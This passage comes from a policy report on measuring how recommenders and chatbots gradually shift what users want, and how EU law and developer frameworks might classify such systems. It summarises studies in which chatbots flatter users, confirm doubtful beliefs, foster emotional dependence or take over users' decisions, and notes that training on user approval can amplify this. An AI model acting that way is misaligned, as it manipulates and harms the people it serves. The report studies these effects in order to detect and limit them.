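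These participants did not spend less time with others, however, so the trial found only a slight form of the dissatisfaction that might precede Mira's withdrawal. It also mainly compared sycophantic chatbots with a neutral one, so it does not show how three weeks with any chatbot compares with three weeks without one.

Letting people choose a chatbot's style might not help much. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice.

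All these participants knew their chatbot was a machine, so the AI Act's duty to tell users this would not have prevented the shifts.

### Does it matter how well the chatbot knows the user?

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether personalised chatbots change people more than chatbots that start afresh each day (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). The 992 participants sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information.

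Most changes were the same in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more useful and became more willing to follow its advice. By the end they also considered it more acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots. Every group used a chatbot, so we can't be sure that the conversations caused these changes. Answering daily questions about closeness could also have contributed.

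Personalisation had some effect, though not always in the expected direction. Over the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The questionnaire group showed no such decline, even though its chatbot had the most information from the start. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a friend. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it still needs to be tested.

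Memory also had few effects in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, although participants clearly noticed it. Memory may have added little because the warm versions seemed to know people even when they had no memory of them. These results suggest that memory alone doesn't make chatbots much more influential within a few weeks. They don't show what happens when an assistant can draw on years of someone's messages, and perhaps their emails.

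### What usage logs show about judgement

People in trials use a chatbot on a schedule and know that researchers are watching. Logs of ordinary use avoid this problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. (Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) They used language models to look for conversations that could weaken a user's judgement in one of three ways:

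- **Beliefs.** The chatbot confirms something false or doubtful, such as a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them.
- **Value judgements.** The user leaves moral questions to the chatbot, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Actions.** The user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages, and follows it closely.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

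These figures describe potential harm. The researchers found signs of actual harm in far fewer conversations, for instance when users regretted sending a message the chatbot had written and said that it "wasn't me". They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgements.

That last result is less reassuring than it seems because the method is best at finding incomplete or temporary changes. The signs included regret and resentment, which people feel when they notice a conflict with their own values. Someone whose values had changed completely would have nothing to regret, just as Viktor no longer objects to his feed.

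Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Training a chatbot on these ratings could make such conversations more common, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. Such conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but one possible reason is that the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed.

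To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each conversation separately and did not track users. Such data may not distinguish a user who asks Claude for a moral verdict once from one who has done so every night for a year, although only the second might have stopped wanting to decide alone.

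## How to measure influence that accumulates

To measure a system's effect on people's preferences, researchers have to question the same people at least twice, because logs of separate conversations are not enough. They also have to estimate how much those preferences would have changed without the system, and subtract that from the change they observe.

### Why tests of single outputs miss it

AI companies often test a chatbot by sending it prompts and scoring the replies. This can reveal that it flatters people, which hints at which way it might push them. It can't show how far a reply moves someone or how much of the effect remains the next day, because the test measures only the replies.

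Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may be curiosity, but one mention a week for ten weeks may be a sign of growing risk, even if the user types the same amount. A test that ignores the dates would treat the two cases alike.

They sort the long-term effects of chatbots into four groups:

| Group | Effects |
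|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Attachment to the chatbot; emotional dependence that displaces other people |
| Cognitive | Loss of skills through lack of practice; too much trust in the chatbot |
| Epistemic | Reinforced delusions; converging opinions; persuasion spread over many sessions; drift in values and goals |
| Clinical | Mental-health problems; compulsive use |

Drift in values and goals is the entry closest to a preference shift. Mitchell and colleagues group it with effects on belief, although people can start to want something else without believing anything new. The evidence for it is thin, since the two works they cite are conceptual. Other entries could also involve a preference shift. Emotional dependence, for example, might include no longer wanting to see friends.

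### Five methods

Mitchell and colleagues compare controlled trials, field studies of ordinary use, and simulations. The table separately lists two more methods, which platforms and outside auditors use.

| Method | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial over weeks | Whether a system changed what people say they want | Slower changes, and people who would never join a trial |
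| Group held back from a change for months or years | The lasting effect of that change on ordinary users | Whatever people think or do outside the platform |
| Surveys joined to usage logs | Whether heavier users change more | Whether the use caused the change |
| Simulated users | Possible harms that would be unethical to test on people | Whether real people would react the same way |
| Automated test accounts | What a live system offers to a certain kind of user | Any effect on a person |

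### How many people a trial needs

The size of a trial depends on d, the smallest difference it should detect, measured in standard deviations (not the d in the habit equation). With n people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) gives n = 15.7/d², usually rounded to 16/d².

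The table applies this rule to a daily push of 0.001 standard deviations, at two rates of fading.

| Length of exposure | Shift if 0.1% fades a day | People per group | Shift if 10% fades a day | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.001 | 16 million | 0.001 | 16 million |
| 14 days | 0.014 | 83,000 | 0.008 | 270,000 |
| 90 days | 0.086 | 2,200 | 0.010 | 160,000 |
| 1 year | 0.31 | 170 | 0.010 | 160,000 |

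If the effect persists, a longer trial needs far fewer people. If it fades quickly, extending the trial beyond a month hardly helps, but in that case the average shift never exceeds 0.01 standard deviations.

These figures include only people who finish. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 1,107 people completed the first session and 999 completed all five, a loss of almost 10%. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, only 981 of 2,539 people finished. To finish with 2,200 people per group, a trial would have to start with about 2,440 per group at the first trial's dropout rate and 5,700 at the second's.

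Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias that arises when those who quit differ from those who stay. Suppose a chatbot changes nobody, but a tenth of its users quit because they dislike talking to a machine, while nobody leaves the comparison group. If the quitters' interest in AI was 0.8 standard deviations below their group's average, the average among those who stay rises by 0.089 standard deviations, about as much as 90 days of real influence in the table.

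Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group so that they could reliably detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The rule above gives only 178, but they wanted at least 90% power and corrected for testing several outcomes. They ended up with about 330 per group, so by the rule they could easily have missed differences smaller than 0.22 standard deviations. If a chatbot's memory added 0.001 standard deviations a day, the effect after five days would be 0.005, and detecting it would take 640,000 people per group.

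Long trials are also expensive. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour for sessions that averaged 26 minutes. At that rate, 90 daily sessions would cost $780 a person, or $3.4 million for two groups of 2,200, before allowing for dropout.

### How Google separated learning from the ads themselves

A large platform can enrol millions of its own users in an experiment without paying them, but it still has to separate lasting changes in people from their immediate reactions to a different product. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google did this when it studied whether people who see worse advertisements in search results learn to ignore advertisements altogether.

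Suppose one group sees more ads than another. The groups will click at different rates on the first day, before anyone has learned anything. Learning then changes the gap over the following months, but so do the seasons and other updates to the search engine, and those changes can be bigger than the learning. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for them with a statistical model, so they changed the design:

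1. One group gets the usual ads (A) and another gets the new ones (B), typically for about three months.
2. Both groups then get the same ads. Any difference that remains must come from what they saw before.
3. To follow the learning while it happens, Google also shows B to a fresh random set of users each day. These users normally see A.
4. On any day, the fresh users and the long-term B group see the same kind of ads, so the difference between them is the learned effect.

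Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, write this comparison as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

learned effect on day t = T₀(t) − Tₜ(t)

T₀(t) is the average on day t among people who have seen B since day 0, and Tₜ(t) is the average among those who see it for the first time that day. If the first group clicks on 7 of every 100 ads and the second on 8, learning has reduced clicks by one per 100 ads.

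In ten tests of this kind, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly following the kind of curve the habit equation produces. Partly because of such studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

Google tracked users through cookies, the small files that identify a browser, and people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality predicted how people's clicking would change, which would be odd if the effect were an artifact of tracking by cookie. Their results are averages for whole groups, so they can't be used to identify which users had learned.

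Having all participants use the same chatbot at the end of a study could improve research on preferences. In the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, people compared their friends with whichever chatbot they were using, so their answers may have reflected which chatbot they had. After a final week with the same chatbot, any remaining difference between the groups would have been better evidence that the people had changed.

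To test whether a feed has changed people's tastes, researchers could ask both groups to rank the same set of videos. Giving both groups the same algorithm isn't enough, because it would still use each person's history and the accounts they follow. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that after a one-week campaign, the effect on app use dropped from 2.1% to 0.9% and then stayed between 0.8% and 1.0% for several more measurements. Some of that persistence may have come from the recommender rather than from a change in the people.

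### Twenty-one months of advertisements on Pandora

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that lasted long enough for the effect to level off. From June 2014 to April 2016, the music service Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine advertising schedules. Listeners kept the same schedule throughout, and new listeners got one when they joined. Those on the heaviest schedule heard about 5.0 ads an hour, compared with 2.7 on the lightest.

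The effect of ads on listening grew for about a year and mostly settled after 12 to 15 months. At first, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end, the same increase reduced it by 0.07%, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated the effect by a factor of three. In the final month, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%.

How long an experiment must run also depends on what it measures. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. The effect on listening again took over a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

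Google and Pandora measured changes in behaviour and didn't ask people whether their values or tastes had changed. Someone who stops clicking on ads may only have learned that they are rarely useful, which is a change in belief. On Pandora, more ads led more people to pay for the version without them, so at least those listeners still wanted the music. The experiments are good evidence that short tests can miss slow learning, but they don't show how fast a feed could change what someone wants.

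### Holding users back for years

Platforms also keep a random group of users, called a holdout group, on an old version after everyone else has moved to a new one. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes using one at Facebook as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. But the experts say that on social media, a change in ranking takes around a month to reach half of its long-term effect on how many people use the platform each day.

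Some effects reverse over time. Facebook switched off several of its quality rules for a random group of users, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts appearing on their screens. After two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout group.

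The experts considered such reversals rare and thought people write about them more often because they are interesting. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time, which is a good reason not to assume that every short test is misleading. But two months is short compared with the year Pandora needed, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run for years are not typical.

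A company that wanted to study preferences could use the holdout groups it already has. It would only need to ask holdout users and other users the same few survey questions every six months, including what they want to see. Measuring activity alone isn't enough, because a feed that gave people a taste for something harmful might make them more active for years.

### Simulated users and test accounts

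With simulated users, researchers can run months of use in a short time and test things they could not ethically do to people, such as encouraging delusions. Some simulated users follow hand-written rules, some follow preference models learned from past records, and many are now played by a language model.

Language models don't yet simulate users very well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people and found the models too cooperative, too alike and too positive in their feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that an assistant's success rate could change by nearly nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

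*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that real users' interests drifted by 0.63 on its measure over three months, compared with 0.17 for simulated users. The two datasets came from different sources, which may explain part of the gap. Still, simulated users whose interests hardly change by themselves would give a poor estimate of the baseline shift in real users' interests.

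Simulators can also mix traits that researchers want to keep separate. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, studied simulated users with separate settings for taste and for how long they browse. Setting the users to browse longer also made them start accepting items that didn't suit their taste and raised their satisfaction scores. An assessor could easily mistake this for a recommender changing people's preferences.

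Researchers can check a simulator by giving it the same task as real people. In *PRISM-X* (2026), each simulated user has a real participant's profile, talks to the same four chatbots and ranks them, so that researchers can compare the simulated and real rankings. A similar check on preference shifts over a year would need a year of data from real people, which the simulation was supposed to replace.

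Auditors can test the live system with automated accounts. An auditor could create two accounts with identical histories, have one linger on every betting video for a month, and count how many more betting videos it gets than the other. The bots that copied extremist viewing histories on YouTube worked similarly. This method needs no private data and little help from the company, and it can show whether a feed reinforces an interest. But the accounts have no tastes and follow the auditor's rules, so the test measures what the system offers, not how people respond.

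### Joining surveys to logs

People do not always judge their own behavior accurately, so a survey alone can miss changes in it. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose chatbot had a memory did not report more intimate conversations than other participants, but the personal details in their messages increased faster over the five days.

Logs record choices, so measures that rely on logs alone, such as the barrier to exit, can't separate a change in what people want from a change in what they were offered. A better study would ask people every few months to rank clearly described options and then compare their rankings with what the system had shown them.

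Outsiders can collect such data without the company's help. In a 2026 working paper, Stalinski describes a browser extension that records people's Facebook use for six weeks. For the next six weeks, it either hides most of the ads or replaces them with ads meant for someone else. Each version has its own control group. Mitchell and colleagues also point to projects in which people donate copies of their chats. Both methods depend on volunteers, who may be less worried about privacy than most people.

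Instead of running a survey, researchers could have a model infer people's values from their messages. Mitchell and colleagues support work on this but warn that such scores are weak approximations unless researchers validate them carefully. For example, someone who never mentions loneliness to a chatbot may still be lonely.

### Choosing the comparison

A holdout group measures a new version's effect relative to the old one. If both versions change what people want in the same way, the difference between them may be close to zero even if each has a large effect compared with no product. The random feed that Carroll and colleagues simulated could serve as a baseline instead, but few real users would tolerate one for a year.

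People with no exposure would make a better baseline for some questions, but trials such as the one by Akbulut and colleagues often lack such a group. Researchers can pay people to stay away from a product, though the people who accept may be the least attached to it. A feed could randomly assign new users as they join, as Pandora has done with new listeners, and study them separately before prolonged use changes them.

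The experiment's two groups must also stay separate. If Ana's friend gets the new feed and sends her its videos, Ana is partly exposed to it too, and the experiment will usually underestimate the effect. The groups can also influence each other through a recommender that learns from both. Sigerson and colleagues note that if the groups' data are kept apart, the recommender may behave differently in the experiment than after launch.

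Researchers can reduce this spillover by assigning whole schools or towns, but people in the same place resemble each other, so each person adds less information. With 50 people per school and a correlation of 0.05 between schoolmates, a trial needs 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many people, so 2,200 per group would become about 7,600.

### Harm to a few, and products that keep changing

The average change can be small even when a minority has changed a great deal. If 1% of users shift by a full standard deviation and nobody else changes, the average moves by 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that takes 160,000 people per group. Counting a serious outcome chosen in advance is much easier. For example, detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in the share of people who give up seeing their friends takes only about 3,800 people per group.

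Averages also mislead when the people most affected leave. Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that added ads between programmes. Clicks per active user rose at first and later returned almost to normal, which made the change look harmless. But users' total clicks over their remaining time with the service fell, because the ads had driven some of them away. A study of preferences should therefore keep questioning people after they delete the app.

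Products rarely stay the same long enough for researchers to measure their cumulative influence. Many long experiments compare an old version with a series of new ones, so researchers can't tell which update caused the difference. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) found no lasting effect of personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify listeners. After the experiment, however, Spotify briefly removed the shelf that had displayed them, and the number of podcasts on its home page varied a lot. The result is therefore weak evidence about what years of constant recommendations would do. Keeping a product unchanged during a trial avoids this problem, but after two years the participants may be using a version that nobody else uses.

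Privacy also limits these studies, because measuring slow change means linking each person's records over months or years, and those records may include health problems or quarrels at home. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting participants change their consent as the study goes on, and adding random noise to the data to protect individuals. But if the noise doubles the standard deviation of the answers, a trial needs four times as many people to detect the same shift. Companies own most of the records of ordinary use, so outside researchers often can't attempt such a study.

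### What a company could know before release

Before release, a company can examine what its training rewards and how far into the future it counts those rewards. It can also score outputs, test the system on simulated users and pay volunteers to try it for some weeks. Together, these checks can reveal whether the system tends to push people in one direction and roughly how strong that push is at first.

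A longer trial could also estimate persistence. Suppose people use a system for 90 days, with the same daily push as before, and then stop for 90 days. If 1% of the shift fades each day, it falls from 0.060 to 0.024 standard deviations during the break. If 0.1% fades each day, it falls from 0.086 to 0.079. About 5,400 people per group would be enough to distinguish these two rates. But at 0.01% a day the shift would end at 0.089, and distinguishing that from 0.079 would take about 160,000 people per group. In the habit equation, rates of 0.1% and 0.01% lead to long-run shifts that differ by a factor of ten.

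Companies can try to predict long-term effects from early signs, such as how many people return within a week. Someone still has to check these predictions against long experiments, and a sign that predicts the effects of notifications may not predict those of a new ranking. A sign can also become less reliable once a company tries to improve it directly. If use on day seven predicts use on day sixty, a company could raise day-seven use by sending everyone a notification that day, without making anyone more likely to stay. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

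Some effects can only be measured after release, including how creators respond to a feed, how users influence each other, whether a small group of users is seriously harmed, and how far a shift goes after several years. To measure them, a company has to withhold the system from a random group of users from the start. If it releases the system to everyone at once, it has no comparison group, and statistical methods may not make up for that. When Goli and colleagues analysed Pandora's data with the usual methods, as if there had been no experiment, more ads appeared to reduce paid subscriptions. The experiment showed that more ads increased subscriptions.

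## Ways to classify systems by cumulative influence

A law could require companies to run long experiments on whether their systems change what users want, but lawmakers would have to decide which systems to include before seeing the results. They need some early sign that a system may change people a lot over time. Possible signs include the number of users, particular features, and a model's ability to manipulate. Lawmakers could also weigh several factors together, create a separate class for systems that people are repeatedly exposed to, or assign systems to provisional tiers and revise the tiers as evidence comes in.

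### Duties for the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Articles 34 and 35, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including serious harm to people's mental wellbeing, and take reasonable measures against them. The assessment must cover the design of their recommender systems.

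Under the DSA, the company has to show that it assessed the risks properly and acted on them. If the European Commission disagrees, it must explain what was inadequate, but it doesn't have to identify a particular user the service harmed. This makes the DSA better suited to gradual harm than the AI Act's ban on manipulation, which applies only if the system used a manipulative technique.

In February 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design breached the DSA. It found that infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The findings also covered autoplay, push notifications and the recommender (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised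 to challenge them. It risks a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance met its reported sales target for 2025. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* describes a similar preliminary finding in July against Instagram and Facebook, with particular concern for children and vulnerable adults.

These cases concern compulsive use of the apps and don't address changes in what people want. A feed could change someone's tastes even if they watched it for a moderate half-hour a day. Kommerskollegium recommends that regulators specify how the DSA's risk duties apply to systems that influence behaviour. That would help here only if the guidance covered shifts in preferences.

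The main weakness is that the size threshold doesn't account for how long people use a system. If a companion app has one million users who each talk to it for 90 minutes a day, they spend 1.5 million hours on it daily. That is twice the total for a platform that 45 million people each use for one minute a day, yet only the platform could be required to assess systemic risks. Counting hours would measure exposure better, though it would still leave out how strongly each hour affects people.

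### Rules for addictive features

Two bills from autumn 2026, neither yet law, would apply to services based more on what they do than on their size. The European Commission presented its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September. It is meant to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November and covers consumers of all ages. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

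#### The KIDS Act

Article 9 of the KIDS Act would ban social media and video-sharing platforms from encouraging "compulsive or excessive use" by minors, whether on purpose or through designs likely to have that effect. Galissaire's examples are autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and pressure to return regularly or lose benefits. Platforms would have to apply these protections to every user unless they had established that the user was over 18, so some adults would get them too.

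The bill also limits exposure directly. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a cap of one hour a day for 13- and 14-year-olds. If a girl cuts her viewing from three hours to one and every hour has the same effect, the habit equation predicts that any shift will settle at a third of its previous level. The cap works without anyone having to measure the shift, but it reduces good influences, such as guitar lessons on video, as much as bad ones.

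For chatbots, Article 14 is the closest either bill comes to a rule about cumulative influence. It would require providers to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). This applies to general chatbots as well as companions. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises to always be there. Each message seems harmless, but over several months the child may come to rely on the companion instead of other people.

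Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that companies would have to prove that their services are safe by design. That puts the burden of proof on the companies, which have the data, but they would have to predict when attachment will become dependency, and the bill gives no clear boundary. Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. Article 14 also does not expressly cover how companies train their models, although training on users' approval can make a chatbot agreeable and affectionate.

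Article 14 would also stop chatbots from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Without that exception, a chatbot could miss a warning sign because it had no access to a minor's mention of suicide the night before. Experiments give only weak support for singling out memory. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues, memory had few effects over days or weeks, while a warm manner had clearer effects. A chatbot that is always affectionate could therefore comply with the rule on memory and still make a child dependent.

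#### The Digital Fairness Act

Adults would get less protection. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the main duty is to provide an off switch. The European Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

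The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a bill that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, keeps that law's focus on commerce. It covers addictive design only where the design counts as a commercial practice towards consumers. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", so even a free video feed that sells its viewers nothing could fall under the law.

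According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), breaking one of the new digital fairness rules would be unfair in itself, so an authority could act against a missing off switch without proving that it changed anyone's decision. In large cross-border cases, the European Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission could also update the rules on addictive features without a full new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to extend to unfair practices offline.

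Features are easy to check, but they are only a rough guide to influence. If a company added a break after every tenth video but left the ranking unchanged, Viktor's feed would still move from pranks to beatings. Conversely, endless scrolling through a catalogue of garden furniture might waste time without changing anyone's tastes.

### Weighing four factors

Nannini proposes a graded test that doesn't depend on any single feature. Courts would use it to decide whether a system on the AI Act's high-risk list poses a "significant risk" and so belongs in that tier. It has four factors:

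- **Decisional weight** is how far the system determines the outcome. A list of suggested courses next to a full catalogue has little weight, while software that decides which job applications a recruiter sees has a lot.
- **Reversibility** is how easily people can undo the decisions that the system influences.
- **Transparency** is whether users can understand the recommendations, and see and correct the system's picture of their preferences.
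- **User agency** is whether they can adjust the system, ignore it or switch to a version without personalisation.

A system that does badly on several factors would normally be high-risk, but good transparency or user control could make up for a weakness elsewhere. The weight given to each factor would vary by field. A provider might need a new assessment after an update that made its system harder to understand. The provider would have to justify leaving the high-risk tier, since it is claiming an exemption.

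Under the current Act, the test could not bring a video feed into the high-risk tier, because it only determines which listed systems can be exempted from that tier. A listed system that profiles people can't be exempted, because it is always high-risk. Nannini suggests that courts read "profiling" narrowly, to exclude systems that only apply users' explicit choices. That might help a news app that sorts articles by the topics its readers ticked, but not one that infers their interests from clicks. Lawmakers would have to amend the Act to use the test for feeds and chatbots.

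A classification based on cumulative influence would also have to specify a period of time. Nannini observes that people can easily change what they read in a news feed, but that the cumulative effects on their worldview may last. Suppose a video feed doesn't explain its choices but has good controls and lets viewers skip anything. If each video is judged separately, the feed rates badly only on transparency. Over a year, it may also rate badly on reversibility, and two bad ratings could put it in the stricter tier. Nannini's suggested weights make that less likely, because they count reversibility for less in informational services than in education.

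Letting one factor offset another is also riskier when a system shapes preferences than when it makes decisions. A job applicant who understands why software rejected her can contest the result. A gambler may understand why an app keeps showing him near misses, and have every control he could ask for, yet still want to bet more each month.

### A separate class for repeated exposure

Chemical regulators have long treated one large exposure and many small ones as separate hazards. The United Nations' Globally Harmonized System, which many countries use to classify and label chemicals, has one class for organ damage after a single exposure and another for organ damage after repeated exposure. A chemical can belong to both. The solvent n-hexane can cause drowsiness after one exposure and nerve damage after months of working with it.

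Toxicologists assign the category for repeated exposure partly by dose. A substance normally goes in the stricter category if rats that swallow it daily for 90 days suffer significant damage at 10 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight. If the damage appears only between 10 and 100 milligrams, the substance usually goes in the milder category. An AI law could copy this structure by giving each system two ratings, one for the harm a single output could do and one for the effects of regular use. A loan scorer would then have a high rating for single outputs and no rating for regular use, while a social media feed might be the reverse.

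Kommerskollegium doesn't propose such a class, but it makes a related comparison with medicines, food additives and financial products. Companies must assess the risks of these products before selling them and keep checking afterwards. The agency argues that this has steered innovation towards safer products without preventing it.

The comparison with chemicals breaks down in several places:

- People agree that a damaged liver is bad. They don't agree on whether Jonas's new love of jazz is, so a test could measure the shift and still not settle the category.
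- Ten milligrams of a solvent is the same dose for everyone, whereas an hour of a personalised feed is different for each viewer.
- A solvent doesn't adapt to the worker who breathes it. A recommender can show more of whatever is having an effect.
- Toxicologists can test animals. Nobody can give a rat a taste for betting videos, and simulated users are still a poor substitute for people.

Toxicology's adjustment for shorter studies doesn't carry over to habit shifts that fade quickly. If toxicologists have only a 28-day study, they multiply the dose limits by about three, assuming that a third of the time requires three times the dose to produce the same effect. In the habit equation, this works if only 0.1% of a shift fades each day, because the shift after 90 days is about three times the shift after 28. If 10% fades each day, the shift is nearly complete by day 28, and waiting until day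 90 adds only about 5%.

Deciding who must produce the evidence is as important as defining the classes. The UN system classifies chemicals on existing data and doesn't require new tests, so a substance that nobody has studied can go without a label. The EU addresses this through its general chemicals law, REACH, which requires more tests as a company's annual tonnage increases. Without a similar duty to test, most feeds would probably stay out of the class because nobody had run a long enough trial.

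### What a model could do if someone misused it

Some AI developers have their own thresholds for manipulation. Google DeepMind added one to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it, and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably be expected to result. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess.

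The phrase about the course of interactions can cover influence that builds up over a conversation or longer. A developer can also test a model for this ability before release, and one test can apply to many products that use the same model, which is an advantage over rules for individual apps.

But the threshold measures how much a model could change people if someone tried to use it that way, and cumulative influence often comes from ordinary use of a product, without anyone intending it. A highly persuasive model may have little cumulative influence if people mostly use it to correct spreadsheets. A much weaker model in a companion app could make people slightly more attached to it every evening without coming near a threshold for severe harm. These frameworks usually don't cover recommenders that only rank videos.

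The developer also sets the threshold, runs the tests and can change its mind. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a main risk category. In April 2025 the company removed it, saying it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. The company may have had good reasons, but a regulator can't rely on a category that a company is free to drop.

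### Provisional tiers

A regulator could give a system a temporary tier rather than settle everything at the start. Similarly, when a promising drug meets an urgent need, European medicines regulators can approve it for a year at a time, on condition that the company keeps supplying data.

For AI, the initial tier could depend on three things a company knows before release: whether it expects the same person to use the system often, whether the system adapts to that person, and whether its training or testing rewards engagement or approval. A system with all three would start in a middle tier, and the company would have to monitor changes in what users want. If the company found little or no change, it could ask for a lower tier. If it found that many users were changing in ways they had said they didn't want, the regulator could raise the tier.

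The KIDS Act partly follows this design, since it would require chatbot providers to assess risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards. However, Roeingh notes that micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. Many companion apps could come from such firms, and their users would then depend on an assessment made before anyone had used the product for long.

The reliability of a provisional tier depends on its comparison group. Suppose a service gains five million users a year and must keep a random 1% of them on a version without personalisation. Even if only a tenth of those 50,000 people answered a survey, the 5,000 responses would exceed the 2,200 per group needed to detect the effect of 90 days of small daily pushes that hardly fade. If the effect faded quickly, 5,000 responses would be far too few to detect it, but the total shift would also stay tiny.

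The greatest danger is that regulators act too late. If a system pushed users' preferences by 0.001 standard deviations a day, and the accumulated shift faded by 0.1% a day, the average user would shift by 0.42 standard deviations in the 18 months a regulator might need to gather data and raise the system's tier. Monitoring also produces false alarms. Among 200 systems that change nobody, about ten would show a statistically significant shift by chance at the usual 5% level, so a regulator should see a result twice before acting on it.

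### Five systems under six methods

The table shows whether each method would put extra duties on five invented systems. The music app, the video feed and the assistant each have 50 million monthly users in the EU, the companion app has one million, and minors use all four. The results for the graded test assume that lawmakers have extended it to every AI system, and the results for repeated exposure are based only on the kind of evidence that exists today.

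| Method | Loan scorer | Music recommender | Short-video feed | Companion chatbot | Assistant with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (DSA) | No | Probably not | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Features (the two bills) | No | Perhaps, for autoplay | Yes | Yes, mainly for minors | Yes, mainly for minors |
| Graded test | Yes | No | Depends on the period | Probably | Depends on the use |
| Repeated-exposure class | No | No | Not until someone tests it | Perhaps | Perhaps |
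| Capability threshold | No | No | No | Only if its model reaches it | Only if its model reaches it |
| Provisional tier | No | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

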